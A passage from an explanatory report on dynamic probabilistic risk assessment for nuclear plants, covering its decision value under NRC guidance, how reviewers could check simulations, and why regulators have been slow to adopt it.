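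The ranking of causes also changes. The shared fault accounts for a quarter of the static total but half of the new one, because the correction mostly reduces the contribution of diesels that fail late. This would give the plant a stronger reason to check its fuel supply. An analyst could get both results from a few integrals, but simulation becomes easier than integration once repairs, batteries and staff shortages interact.

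Siu describes tools that fall between this model and a fully coupled one, for problems in which a limited set of equations captures the physics. The French utility EDF developed one of them, PyCATSHOO, which engineers used in the early design of the ASTRID reactor. The cost of dynamic PRA can therefore vary with the problem, and a plant does not need a coupled simulation to answer a question about repair times.

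### When a new estimate can change a decision

The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, shows where a different risk estimate could matter. It applies when an operator asks to change a plant's licensing basis, for example to keep a pump out of service longer during repairs. The operator calculates how much the change would raise the plant's core damage frequency, and the result falls into one of three bands.

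| Increase in core damage frequency per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it without requiring a figure for the plant's total, unless the total may be considerably above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it only if the plant can reasonably show that its total is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a static model puts the increase at 10⁻⁷ and a dynamic model halves it to 5 × 10⁻⁸. Both figures are well inside the lowest band, so the decision is the same. But if the static model gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the dynamic one gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, the request moves from the band that the NRC does not normally consider to one that it does, provided the plant's total is low enough. Both examples are hypothetical.

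The reduction from 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ is a factor of 2.5. A pessimistic time limit alone can produce a gap this large, as in the earlier example of a crew with limited time, but an analyst can correct that error with an integral. The benefit of the dynamic simulation therefore includes only the decisions it changes that a simpler correction would not.

The static estimate also has to be close enough to a boundary for the dynamic result to cross it. A 12% reduction, about the most that closely matched models usually showed, would move an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ below 10⁻⁵, but not one of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. A fivefold reduction, like the one for pipe breaks at Zion, could do so for estimates up to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but only if it applied to the whole increase.

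The NRC deliberately leaves the boundaries vague for requests it reviews, calling them "not definitive", and it reviews a request more intensively as it approaches one. It also considers whether the plant keeps enough safety margin and independent layers of protection. A slightly better figure may therefore change the amount of review but not the outcome. The limits are stricter when a plant approves its own changes under an established programme. The plant cannot accept a figure above the guideline, although it can still ask the NRC to review the case.

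The plant must meet a second set of limits, ten times lower, for the large early release frequency. This is the expected number of accidents per year that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A simulation that ends at core damage does not calculate this frequency directly.

The guide mainly concerns the increase in risk, so correcting the plant's total is useful only if the correction affects the accidents that the change would make more likely. A pessimistic total can hide an increase. Suppose that blackouts in which the steam-driven pumps fail happen 10⁻⁵ times a year, and that the crew then saves the core with fire-fighting water 70% of the time. If the plant reduced its staff and the success rate fell to 50%, the core damage frequency would rise by 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is in the middle band. A static model that gives no credit for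 fire water would show no increase, because it counts all these accidents as core damage both before and after the change. A more realistic model would reveal the increase. The numbers are invented, but the Idaho researchers found this kind of omission in a real static model.

### A rule for breaking even

The decision value of an analysis can be written as a simple test. The analysis is worth doing if

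p × V > C

where p is the chance that it changes the decision, V is how much better the new decision is than the old one, and C is the cost of the analysis. Someone has to estimate p before doing the work, from how close the static estimate is to a boundary and how large the correction could plausibly be.

All the numbers in the table are invented. A plant would gain $10 million over several years from a licence change, and a coupled simulation costs $0.8 million. To repay its cost, the analysis needs at least an 8% chance of changing the decision.

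| Situation | Chance of changing the decision | Expected gain | Cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static estimate of 10⁻⁷ | 0.5% | $0.05 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Static estimate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% | $3 million | $0.8 million | Yes |
| Same estimate, after a cheaper correction has failed | 7% | $0.7 million | $0.8 million | No |

The last row assumes that a refined static analysis costing $0.05 million would change the decision in 25 cases out of 100, and that the simulation would change it in those 25 and five more. If the refined analysis does not change the decision, the simulation would do so in only five of the remaining 75 cases. So a simulation that seems well worth its cost compared with doing nothing may not be worth it once the analyst has tried the cheaper method.

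Reusing the model can reverse the result again. If the plant has three such requests and the second and third simulations cost only $0.2 million each, the total cost is $1.2 million and the expected gain is $2 million. Reuse is the best economic argument for building dynamic tools before any single decision justifies them, but it requires several decisions that are close to a boundary and that static corrections cannot resolve.

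The test also assumes that the dynamic analysis is right, but an error in its settings, such as the coarse time intervals at Zion, could change a decision. Suppose that, in the second row, one in five changed decisions is a mistake that costs $20 million. The expected gain then falls from $3 million to $1.2 million, or from $2.2 million to $0.4 million after subtracting the cost of the analysis.

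Measuring V is harder than this arithmetic suggests. In 2014 Abolhelm, Pence and colleagues wrote in *Toward Demonstrating the Monetary Value of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that nobody had formally estimated the financial return on PRA of any kind. They proposed a method for the South Texas plant that adds up the operating savings and avoided accident losses from each use of PRA, then subtracts the cost of that use and of maintaining the model. One use, since 2007, lets maintenance staff exceed the standard time limits for repairs when the added risk is small, which prevents unnecessary shutdowns. The paper did not yet include a result.

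Avoided accident losses are usually small by comparison. If a core damage accident would cost $20 billion and an analysis leads a plant to lower its core damage frequency by 10⁻⁶ per year, the expected saving is $20,000 a year. At the 7% discount rate that Abolhelm and colleagues take from NRC guidance, 20 years of such savings are worth about $215,000 today, much less than the $0.8 million for the simulation. Under these invented figures, a plant would have more reason to pay for an analysis that might justify relaxing a requirement than for one that might reveal a danger. A regulator that wants to find non-conservative errors may have to do the analysis itself or require plants to do it.

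Abolhelm and colleagues also warn that a change in calculated risk may reflect only a change in the modelling. In the loss-of-power example, better modelling of late diesel failures halved the calculated core damage frequency but made the plant no safer. The lower number is useful only if the plant's operator or regulator then does something different.

### Simulating only a few sequences

Analysts can limit the cost by keeping the static model and simulating only the parts where timing could matter. The Ohio State team first identified items in an existing PRA that needed dynamic treatment, then compared static and simulated results to find the event tree sequences that needed correcting.

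Mandelli, Alfonsi and colleagues (2021) developed algorithms that compare the static model's sequences or minimal cut sets with simulated accidents and put corrections back into the model. Where the two differ, the analyst can change the probability of a cut set or add a new branch or sequence to the tree. Mandelli and colleagues think dynamic PRA has had few practical applications partly because researchers developed it as an alternative to the models that plants already use.

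The Ohio State team also suggested using a limit surface, the boundary between the combinations of conditions that damage the core and those that do not. Choi and Kim's curve of latest safe valve times is a simple example. Once analysts know the boundary, they can recalculate the probability of core damage for new failure rates or crew times without rerunning the thermal-hydraulic code, unless the plant's physics has changed.

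This approach saves money because the plant keeps its static software and staff, and component rankings remain quick to calculate. It also needs far fewer simulations. If an analyst simulated five of the 54 sequences in the Idaho blackout model 400 times each, the work would take 2,000 runs instead of the 20,000 in the Idaho study.

If the aim is to correct an overestimate, analysts can reliably use static results to choose which sequences to simulate. If the calculated increase is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the plant needs to bring it below 10⁻⁵, the correction must remove more than 2 × 10⁻⁶. A sequence that contributes 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less cannot provide that correction alone, even if its true frequency is zero, and at most five sequences can contribute more. The analyst can start with those and ignore the rest unless several small corrections might together be enough.

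The guide is unreliable for finding underestimates, because a sequence that looks negligible in the static model may not be negligible in reality. In the Korean simulation of a lost grid connection, the sequence that became nine times as frequent supplied 1.4% of the static total but 13% of the dynamic one. A rule that selected only sequences above 5% of the static total would have missed it but selected the sequence that lost most of its probability. The analyst might then have lowered that sequence's figure without noticing where the lost probability had gone.

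A screening rule can allow for this by multiplying each static frequency by the largest factor by which it could plausibly be too low, then ranking the sequences. If dependence between failures could make a sequence 30 times more frequent, one that contributes 1% of the total could add another 29%, so it deserves a simulation. Multiplying does not help with a sequence that the static model omits, because its frequency there is zero. Static screening would probably have missed the flaw in the José Cabrera emergency procedure, because the utility's PSA lacked some of the sequences that exposed it.

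Analysts can reduce this blind spot by running some random simulations outside the selected sequences. If *N* such runs produce no unexpected core damage, they can be 95% confident that the probability of such damage is below about 3/*N* per run. To rule out an unlisted path with a probability of 1 in 4,000, the total conditional core damage probability in the loss-of-power example, they would need about 12,000 runs, more than the Ohio State team made with RELAP5-3D. They would need fewer runs if they raised the failure probabilities in the simulation and corrected for this afterwards.

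It takes less computation to search the whole tree with a model that has no physics code, like the one for Three Mile Island, and run the physics code only on the sequences the search finds. The Korean program found the ninefold change this way. Such a search can find errors in order, timing and staffing, but not a wrong success criterion, because it takes those criteria from the static model.

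## Can a reviewer check a dynamic model?

A plant that uses a simulation to support a request must still convince the regulator that the result is right. With a static PRA, reviewers can check a ranked list of failure combinations line by line. A dynamic PRA instead produces thousands of simulated histories, and some of its errors can't be detected from the final number. Reviewers can still check such a model, but only if the analysts prepare material that a static PRA produces automatically. The methods for preparing it are still being tested.

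### What a reviewer does with a static PRA

A reviewer starts with the minimal cut sets, ranked by frequency. The loss-of-power example has 32 of them. There are sixteen ways to lose both diesels, and each leads to core damage either if the power is still off after 8 hours, or if the steam-driven pump fails and the power is still off after 1 hour. These are the top five:

| Rank | What fails after the grid is lost | Frequency per year | Share of total |
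|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both diesels stop later in the mission, power still off after 8 hours | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 20% |
| 2 | Shared fault disables both diesels, power still off after 8 hours | 1.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 19% |
| 3 | A stops later, B is in maintenance, power still off after 8 hours | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9% |
| 4 | B stops later, A is in maintenance, power still off after 8 hours | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9% |
| 5 | Both diesels stop later, steam-driven pump fails, power still off after 1 hour | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 6% |

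The reviewer first checks whether each cut set, or combination of failures, would cause the accident, and whether any expected ones are missing. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from the American power industry's research institute, states the principle: "If the cut sets are correct, then the fault tree is correct."

Next, the reviewer traces each number to its source. The first line depends on a diesel failure rate of 0.001 per hour, which the reviewer can compare with industry records such as Ma's. In one of its static models, the NRC lists the name, description, input data and calculated probability of such events. When that model samples the uncertainty, it gives components that share data the same value.

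The reviewer can then double the diesels' hourly failure rate and find, in a minute with a calculator, that the core damage frequency rises from 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This works because, as Siu notes, a conventional PRA is largely linear in its inputs, so a small change in a probability has a small and predictable effect.

Importance measures summarise many such changes. The NRC's rule on low-significance equipment relies on two of these measures, which are easy to compute from the present risk R₀, the risk R⁺ with the component failed, and the risk R⁻ with the component perfectly reliable.

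- Fussell-Vesely importance is (R₀ − R⁻)/R₀, the share of the risk that involves the component's failure. For the shared diesel fault it is 0.25.
- Risk achievement worth is R⁺/R₀, the factor by which the risk rises if the component fails. For the shared fault it is 500, because losing both diesels becomes certain instead of having a probability of 0.0020.

### The same steps with a million histories

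Suppose an analyst runs a million direct simulations of the same plant, and about 250 histories end in core damage. Every history has the same weight, one in a million, so the reviewer can't rank them by weight. No two are alike, because details such as the running time of diesel A differ, with 9.3 hours in one history and 9.4 in another. The reviewer has 250 separate histories to check, compared with 32 combinations from the static model.

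A single simulated history can be easier to follow than a cut set because it gives events in the order they happened, and Siu thinks such narratives help even experts understand a PRA. But one history shows only that the model gave a sensible result in that run. The inputs are also harder to trace, since the result depends on rules for repairs, batteries and crews as well as on failure rates.

A reviewer who changes an input must run the simulation again, and random error can hide the effect. With 250 core damage histories, the 95% confidence interval is about ±12%, so a reviewer could not reliably detect a change of 5%. Reusing the same random draws in both runs reduces the noise, but then the reviewer needs the program and the computing time to run it. A coupled model may also respond abruptly to a changed input, as the Spanish coolant pump simulations did, so a reviewer who tries only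 two values could draw the wrong conclusion.

### Errors that do not show in the result

Siu's advice to NRC reviewers focuses on where a simulation can go wrong unnoticed. Many of his points are theoretical, he says, because reviewers have little experience with dynamic PRAs used for real decisions.

One place to check is the inputs, because a sub-model, such as one for heat transfer, holds only over a certain range of conditions. Suppose it is valid within a factor of 3 of an input's median. If the input has a lognormal distribution with an error factor of 3, 10% of random draws fall outside the valid range. With an error factor of 10, 43% do. Siu notes that some analysts choose wide distributions just to avoid the work of expressing what they know. He advises reviewers to find out whether the program detects out-of-range values and what it does with them.

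Drawing linked inputs independently can produce physically impossible plants and make the worst accidents too rare. If two inputs each have a 5% chance of being dangerously low, and the physics makes them fall together, both are low in 5% of real accidents. Drawing them independently makes both low in only 0.25% of simulated accidents, one-twentieth as often. Siu suspects that developers have spent little time on this problem, and expects it to be noticed only when a result looks odd.

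Thermal-hydraulic codes sometimes hang, meaning the calculation converges so slowly that it never finishes. Developers usually stop the run and may count it as a system failure, a conservative choice that can greatly overstate the risk. If an analyst runs 20,000 simulations and the true conditional core damage probability is 1 in 4,000, about five runs end in core damage. If 20 other runs hang and count as core damage, the estimate is about five times the true value. Discarding those 20 runs could make the estimate too low, because codes may hang most often in the extreme conditions that lead to damage.

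Some events never appear in the sample because they are too rare or the model leaves them out. Siu describes a traffic simulation used to judge evacuation plans around a nuclear plant. It varied the average speed with the weather but included no crashes and no drivers heading against the traffic. He also describes operators who shut down a reactor because they had lost contact with a diver in a pump house shared with its twin reactor. No physical model of pumps would generate that event. Siu suggests comparing the simulated accidents with records of real incidents, which would catch at least some omissions.

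Surrogate models, the fast approximations that replace a slow physics code, are so complex that Siu thinks reviewers may only be able to test them as black boxes, by comparing inputs with outputs. This takes many physics runs when accidents are rare. In the Korean blackout study, the error rate that mattered was five mislabeled histories in a million. To be 95% confident that a surrogate's error rate is lower than that, a reviewer would have to check it against about 600,000 physics runs and find no errors, but the surrogate is meant to avoid that many runs. Testing it mainly near the boundary between safe and damaged cores would take far fewer runs, if someone knows where the boundary is.

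The last hazard is how analysts present results. Idaho National Laboratory has produced video animations of hypothetical floods reaching a plant. Siu warns that such videos suggest extreme precision and have a strong emotional effect. A worker forgetting to realign a valve after a test could matter more to the risk, but analysts are unlikely to animate that error.

### Recovering cut sets from simulations

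The most direct remedy is to turn the histories back into something like a list of cut sets. Picoco and Rychkov (2024), in *Bridging the gap between Static and Dynamic Probabilistic Assessment*, describe a procedure that the French utility EDF developed with its PRA practitioners for a real plant study. The simulation modelled the timing of events but no physics. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the number of core damage histories by the total number, and calculate the random error.
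2. Delete redundant entries, so that each history reads as a clear sequence of events. Analysts check a sample of these in detail.
3. Delete everything except failures and maintenance outages.
4. Group the histories that have the same failures in the same order, and record the earliest, average and latest time of each failure.
5. Merge the groups that differ only in order.

Each group has a probability, so the analyst can rank the groups. Each group in step 4 links back to its individual histories, so the reviewer can check the grouping.

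The final list looks like minimal cut sets but does not mean the same thing. In an example from Picoco and Rychkov, the grid and both diesels fail, and a small pump must then protect the seals of the main coolant pumps. In one group of histories, the batteries are already empty when the plant needs this pump, so the controls cannot start it and the core is damaged. In another group, the batteries still work and the controls send the signal, but the pump itself fails. The second group has all the failures of the first plus one more, so a static program would wrongly delete it as redundant, even though a working pump would have saved the core in that group.

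A reviewer therefore cannot assume that the combination "grid, diesel A, diesel B" in such a list is always enough to damage the core, because it is enough only for some timings. One solution is to put the timing into the list. VTT, a Finnish research centre, describes a method that produces prime implicants, which are minimal combinations of conditions that can each include a state and a time. VTT calls them "multi-state and timed minimal cut sets".

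Eraerds, Mateos Canals and colleagues (2025), in *Making Sense of Dynamic PSA Results*, extracted combinations of this kind from a physics simulation. The German research organisation GRS did the work with funding from the Swiss nuclear regulator. In the simulated scenario, the reactor is shut down with its water level lowered, and a false signal stops heat removal, which the crew must restore before the pressure rises too far. The team generated 100 dynamic event trees containing 11,775 histories. They ranked the variables with machine learning and used their knowledge of the plant to choose three: how many heat removal systems the crew restarted, which pressure relief valve on the reactor side failed last and how, and which one on the steam side failed last and how.

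In some of the resulting groups, most histories ended the same way. In one, no heat removal restarted and the last relief valve to fail was the second safety valve, which stuck closed. Of its 503 histories, 483 ended with the reactor above its design pressure. Other groups were mixed. When a reactor-side valve stuck open, 3,380 histories ended in core damage and 1,325 ended safely, but the safe ones had the larger total probability, 0.020 against 0.013. A reviewer who treated that whole group as core damage would overstate its probability of core damage by a factor of 2.5.

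For the overpressure group, the researchers then derived seven specific combinations. One, in which the emergency feedwater pump also fails, accounts for about three-quarters of the probability. Another includes a time cutoff. With feedwater working but certain injection valves unavailable, the pressure exceeds its limit only if the safety valve sticks before 425 minutes. The simulations showed overpressure for a failure at 375 minutes but not at 425, so the real cutoff is somewhere between, and the team chose the later time to be cautious. Eraerds and colleagues suggest adding such combinations to an existing static PSA. They warn that their probabilities should be treated with caution, since real operators would probably make more attempts to restore cooling than the model allowed.

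These methods give reviewers a list they can read, but the analyst's judgement shapes the list. Another team might choose different variables and get different groups. Lee, Gwak and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Post-processing Method for Extracting Success Criteria*, instead derive success criteria from dynamic event tree runs, which would let a reviewer compare them with the criteria in the static model.

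### Ranking components without cut sets

Importance measures do not strictly need cut sets. An analyst can estimate R⁺ from the share of histories that end in core damage when the component failed, and R⁻ from the share that do when it worked. *Measuring Risk Importance in a Dynamic PRA Framework* (Mandelli, Ma and colleagues, 2018) extends the classical measures to simulated data in a similar way and applies them to a large pipe break. The estimates are unreliable for rare failures. In 20,000 histories of the imaginary plant, the shared diesel fault would occur about ten times, so its rank would depend on those few histories.

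The classical measures also treat failure as a single event, but in a simulation, a pump that stops after 20 hours does less harm than one that never starts. In *Development of Risk Importance Measures for Dynamic PRA Based on Risk Triplet*, Zheng, Tamaki and colleagues (2024) tested three measures. Each compares one result with and without the failure: how often the accident happens, how much radioactive material is released, or how soon the release begins. If a release begins after 20 hours on average but after 10 hours when a certain valve fails, the valve scores 2 on timing, even if the accident is no more frequent.

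Researchers tried the measures on a station blackout at a boiling water reactor, with 1.34 million sampled sequences. Containment integrity ranked highest for frequency. How the containment failed and when cooling water injection ended strongly affected the size and timing of the release. A list of cut sets would not show the effect on timing. But the researchers used a machine-learning surrogate for part of the calculation, so a reviewer would have to check that as well.

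None of this is routine yet. At a conference in July 2026, Smith and Borgonovo still described the work on importance measures for dynamic models as "limited" (*Obtaining System- and Component-Level Insights from Importance Measures*). Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together to see which ones matter. Siu considers it sound in principle but did not know whether it was ready for routine use or would produce anything a reviewer could readily apply. According to *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)* (Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith, 2026), an international survey and workshop found that identifying the main contributors to risk remained an open technical problem, partly because dynamic models produce no minimal cut sets. The group is now organising a benchmark on processing results for this purpose.

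### Static PRAs are not validated either

Supporters of dynamic PRA can reply that reviewers hold it to a stricter standard than static PRA. Nobody can validate a core damage frequency of 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year by waiting for accidents, since 400 such reactors would have one about every 425 years. Siu says that neither kind has been validated in the traditional sense, for similar reasons.

A readable list can also mislead a reviewer. The top cut set in the table is that both diesels stop and the power is still off after 8 hours. It doesn't show that the 8 hours are counted from the loss of the grid, an assumption that doubled the plant's calculated core damage frequency. A reviewer could confirm every number in that line and miss this. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *Dynamic Methods in PSA* describes an actual analysis in which a static model ranked the larger pipe breaks as the most dangerous,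 but the dynamic event tree showed that the chance of core damage was much the same for every break size.

Kee and Cheng, in *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, list further assumptions built into static PRA, such as steady-state availability and accidents that start at random regardless of the plant's history. They object most to how static PRA treats shared faults. In their view, it assumes that a hidden fault stays in all the redundant machines until an accident reveals it, whereas plants usually find such faults in tests and remove the cause. They are promoting their own simulation method, which they concede needs more data and computing and is harder to interpret.

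Their proposal also shows why review remains a concern despite the static model's hidden assumptions. Siu warns that analysts who model physical mechanisms are tempted to take full credit for fixing every problem they model, and says that how much credit a fix deserves has long been disputed. A reviewer who distrusts the static model's treatment of shared faults can change one number, 0.0005, and see the effect at once, but in a simulation the same judgement is spread over rules for testing, diagnosis and repair. Dynamic PRA can therefore hide assumptions by including too many, and these are harder to probe than the ones static PRA leaves out, once somebody has asked the right question.

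Large static PRAs are not easy to review either. In *A Methodology for Reviewing Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, Derby developed a procedure for reducing their detail and tested it on the PSA for the Zion plant. He used it to identify the three dominant initiating events and rebuild the risk estimate in simplified form.

Reviewers could deal with the validation problem as they already do for thermal-hydraulic codes. Siu explains that they decide whether such a code is acceptable for a specified use based on the available evidence, including comparisons with other codes. The US Department of Defense uses a similar process, called accreditation, for military simulations. The NRC also applies the idea to static PRAs, which must be good enough to provide sufficient confidence for a particular decision. Siu advises reviewers of a dynamic PRA to judge both the general software and the model of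 the particular plant.

This approach would work best for models of equipment and physics. Evidence about crews is thinner. Researchers have compared the Accident Dynamics Simulator with data from a study of operating crews at Halden in Norway, but only for a few scenarios. A model might therefore be acceptable for estimating how long batteries last but not for predicting whether a crew will switch off a pump.

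### What a reviewable submission would contain

The most useful thing to give a reviewer would be a simulation that first reproduces the static result, as the Korean simulation of a lost grid connection did. If the analyst then switches on one timing rule at a time and reports the result after each, the reviewer can see which assumption changed the result and can question it. Analysts can do this for any model that starts from an existing static PRA.

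The submission should state the decision it supports and the range of accidents for which the model is meant, with the evidence for that range. It would also need to disclose:

- for each important input, its distribution, its source, the range in which the sub-model is valid, and the other inputs it depends on, with a count of the draws that fell outside the range;
- the number of runs that hung, and the result if all of them count as damage and if all count as safe;
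- the effect of lower cut-offs and of finer time intervals, which changed the Zion result so much;
- ranked groups of core damage histories, with times and with links to the individual histories;
- the rare but severe histories listed separately, so that grouping cannot bury them;
- a test of any surrogate against the physics code, concentrated near the boundary between safe and damaged cores.

The reviewer also needs a way to ask "what if" questions. Siu returns to this several times, and suggests that a simplified version might do if the full model is unavailable or too complicated. For the imaginary plant, that could be a small program that models two diesels, a battery and a repair team, which a reviewer could run on a laptop. If its answer differed from the full model's by a factor of five, the applicant would have to explain why.

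Nobody yet knows how long a review of a dynamic PRA would take or what criteria reviewers would apply. Dang and colleagues report that both reviewers and the organisations that might submit a dynamic PRA see this uncertainty as a significant hurdle. They recommend a pilot case in which a decision based on a dynamic PRA would go through the whole acceptance process.

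## Why have nuclear regulators been slow to use dynamic PRA?

Nuclear regulators have paid for research on dynamic PRA for more than thirty years but have rarely based a decision on it, mainly, it seems, because they can already answer most of their questions with static PRA and know how to check the results. Simulation has gained acceptance mostly where no static method would work, or where the people making the decision had developed the tool themselves. The lack of a standard, limited funding and unconvincing demonstrations have also slowed the adoption of dynamic PRA, but each is partly a result of its not being used.

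### What the NRC has paid for

The NRC supported the early work through grants to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which led to Acosta and Siu's tube-rupture simulation. It later funded studies at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California at Los Angeles. Kevin Coyne of the NRC co-wrote a 2012 Sandia report on developing and applying a dynamic model and worked on the Accident Dynamics Simulator, so the agency has had staff with direct experience of these tools.

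The NRC also studied digital control systems, which plants are installing because their analogue equipment is becoming obsolete. Timing can matter in these systems, for example when a sensor reading arrives late over a congested network. In 2009 the agency published a study that modelled a digital feedwater controller with traditional PRA methods. A year later Tunc Aldemir of Ohio State University and his colleagues published an analysis of digital control systems that used two dynamic methods.

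Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches*, wrote that it was still not fully settled whether these systems need detailed time-dependent models. Fault trees can represent the systems, but they do not explicitly include failures caused by timing. Brinkman and colleagues suggested checking the fault trees against small example calculations that follow the system through time, and suspected that the main difficulty was a shortage of detailed data.

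In the United States, the Department of Energy has provided more substantial funding, paying Idaho National Laboratory to develop software for the nuclear industry, including RAVEN. But Siu wrote in 2019 that he knew of no decision about an American plant that relied on such tools.

That is probably still true in late 2026, although the evidence is indirect. In July 2026 Dang and colleagues described published case studies and recommended a pilot review. They would probably have mentioned a completed NRC review, because the United States takes part in their working group and the NRC hosted the group's workshop on the subject. They could easily have missed a dynamic calculation that played a minor supporting role in a decision.

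### An international report, six years in the making

The working group belongs to the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), through which OECD member countries cooperate on nuclear power. Röwekamp, Gordon and colleagues (2022) report in *Recent Tasks of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Working Group WGRISK* that it began its task on dynamic PRA in 2019. After surveying its members' experience, the group held a workshop at the NRC's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, in November 2023. An NRC employee chaired the organising committee. The workshop drew 70 experts and included 24 presentations, according to the NEA's *Discussing dynamic probabilistic safety assessment and its role in risk-informed decision making* (2023). The agency's description of the event, *International Workshop on Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, called the published case studies "primarily research-oriented" and acknowledged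 that technical and organisational obstacles remained.

The group completed its report, *Dynamic PSA Methodologies – Preparing for the Future*, in 2025. As of July 2026 it had not yet been published, but Dang and colleagues were offering preprints on request.

Dang and colleagues count at least eight methods or programs that researchers have demonstrated in published case studies, covering both core damage and what happens after it. These studies produced insights that might be less evident in a static PRA, for example about success criteria, emergency procedures and the hydrogen an accident generates. But the main hurdle to using these tools is still uncertainty about how a review would go.

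The group plans a short opinion paper on the state of the method, besides its benchmark on interpreting results. Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN (2026), reports that the group presented a technical document and follow-up work on dynamic PRA to the NEA's safety committee in Paris.

This work will probably take years. The group began comparing ways to model digital control systems in late 2021 and expects the committee to endorse the final report by the end of 2026. Its comparison of codes for calculating harm outside a plant ran from late 2023 to June 2026. If the dynamic benchmark takes a similar time, its results will arrive between 2029 and 2031. The pilot review is a longer-term recommendation, so it could come even later.

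The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has run a parallel project since 2018, with extra funds from the United States. The IAEA encourages its member states to explore advanced forms of PRA and offers training in them. Brinkman and colleagues, reporting on the project, expected better models of combined hazards and portable equipment to bring early benefits, but they listed dynamic PRA among the topics whose benefits would take longer.

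### Where decision makers already accept simulation

Some dynamic analyses have informed nuclear decisions for decades, usually under another name. The Level 3 calculations that Siu classes as dynamic track a radioactive plume in the wind and estimate the doses people receive. Level 2 analyses can also be closer to dynamic PRA than Level 1 analyses are. Level 2 and Level 3 analyses both played a role in the NRC's decision to let the Indian Point plant near New York City keep operating, which Siu dates to 1983, though the Commission opinion he cites is from 1985. He also considers the safety assessments of underground waste repositories to be dynamic PRAs.

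Governments rely on Level 3 calculations even though different programs do not always give the same results. Dang and colleagues describe the comparison that ended in June 2026, in which six organisations from five countries each used a different program to analyse the same imaginary release. The results for the spread of the plume agreed well in unstable weather and less well in stable weather, and the doses from contaminated food varied most. How each team interpreted the problem also affected the results significantly, and the teams needed three rounds of calculation to reduce this effect. Yet in many countries a plant needs a Level 3 PRA to show that it meets the radiological risk criteria. An event tree cannot calculate a dose ten kilometres downwind, so regulators have no static alternative.

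Reactor designers have also used dynamic methods. In France, EDF's PyCATSHOO supported early design work on the systems that would have removed heat from the ASTRID reactor after shutdown. A large pool of sodium warms up slowly, so equipment may fail and return to service before the fuel is in danger. Static trees represent this sequence poorly. Siu cites the 1982 analysis of the Creys-Malville reactor as an earlier example.

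In such cases, Siu points out, the designers have already decided that the method is worth its cost, which removes many of the economic and social obstacles. But their decision does not show that a regulator would accept the result. France shelved ASTRID in 2019, before a regulator could review the analysis as part of a licence application.

Spain's regulator is the clearest exception. Its staff used their own dynamic analysis to require changes to the emergency procedures at the José Cabrera plant. They could act on the result without having to persuade an outside reviewer that the method was sound.

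### Static PRA is hard to displace

These exceptions support Siu's view that the success of static PRA may be the greatest obstacle to dynamic PRA. Simulation became established in Level 3 analysis, where there was no competing static method. For core damage, plants already have static models, along with software, trained staff, standards and guidance. According to Dang and colleagues, the role of PRA is growing in all 22 countries that answered the working group's latest survey, so regulators' caution about dynamic PRA does not come from a dislike of PRA in general.

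Static tools are also improving, which leaves fewer questions that only a simulation can answer. In *Introduction and Demonstration of the I&AB Quantification Method*, Bäckström, Bouissou and colleagues describe a way to add timing to RiskSpectrum, one of the static programs in the German flooding comparison. They argue that real plant models are too large for a fully dynamic analysis of anything but trivial accidents. One of them works for EDF, so the French utility has invested in both approaches.

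Brinkman and colleagues, including Siu and Idaho's Diego Mandelli, now see dynamic PRA mainly as a complement to static PRA. A regulator could therefore accept it without abandoning the static analysis. But this also makes dynamic PRA easier to postpone, because the static analysis still works without it.

### Standards tend to follow use

No standard defines what a dynamic model must be able to do or which tools are acceptable, which Brinkman and colleagues call an important challenge. But a trial American standard for advanced reactors, issued in 2013, explicitly allows methods other than event trees and fault trees if they meet the same requirements. Siu adds that NRC programmes already use software quality standards that could apply to simulation codes.

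The history of static PRA suggests that regulators can use a method before it has a standard. The NRC considered PRA results in the Indian Point case in the 1980s, but the first American standard for static PRA of nuclear plants appeared only in 2002. Brinkman and colleagues also note that a standard for dynamic PRA is difficult to write without practical experience. The lack of a standard is therefore probably more a result of dynamic PRA's disuse than the original cause of it.

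The lack of a precedent is a bigger problem for whichever plant goes first. In an earlier example, a simulation costing $0.8 million had an expected gain of $3 million. If the plant sees only an even chance that the NRC will accept the method, the expected gain falls to $1.5 million. If it also expects to spend $1 million answering reviewers' questions, it loses $0.3 million on average after paying for the simulation. These figures are invented, but plants have a real incentive to let another go first, because later applicants would benefit from the first one's spending without sharing it. A pilot review paid for by several organisations would spread that cost.

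### No money without applications, no applications without money

Critics sometimes treat the lack of applications after so many years as evidence against dynamic PRA. Siu describes the situation as a "Catch 22". Organisations that want near-term results have invested little, so universities have worked on very small budgets and produced academic demonstrations. These demonstrations do not interest sponsors, who also have to pay to maintain the current PRA tools.

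The Department of Energy has funded dynamic PRA work at Idaho National Laboratory for more than a decade, and Siu hoped in 2019 that funding on this scale might break this cycle. The laboratory has since produced more studies and tools, and researchers in France and India have also used its RAVEN software. But no American licensing decision based on this work is known.

Spain's regulator has worked for decades with the Technical University of Madrid, a collaboration that Siu treats as an exception to the usual pattern of funding. The regulator also had procedures to check and the authority to change them. In the United States, the Department of Energy paid for the tools but does not license commercial plants, and the plants that might use them already had static models. Funding can therefore make tools available without creating a need for them.

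### Doubts about the demonstrations

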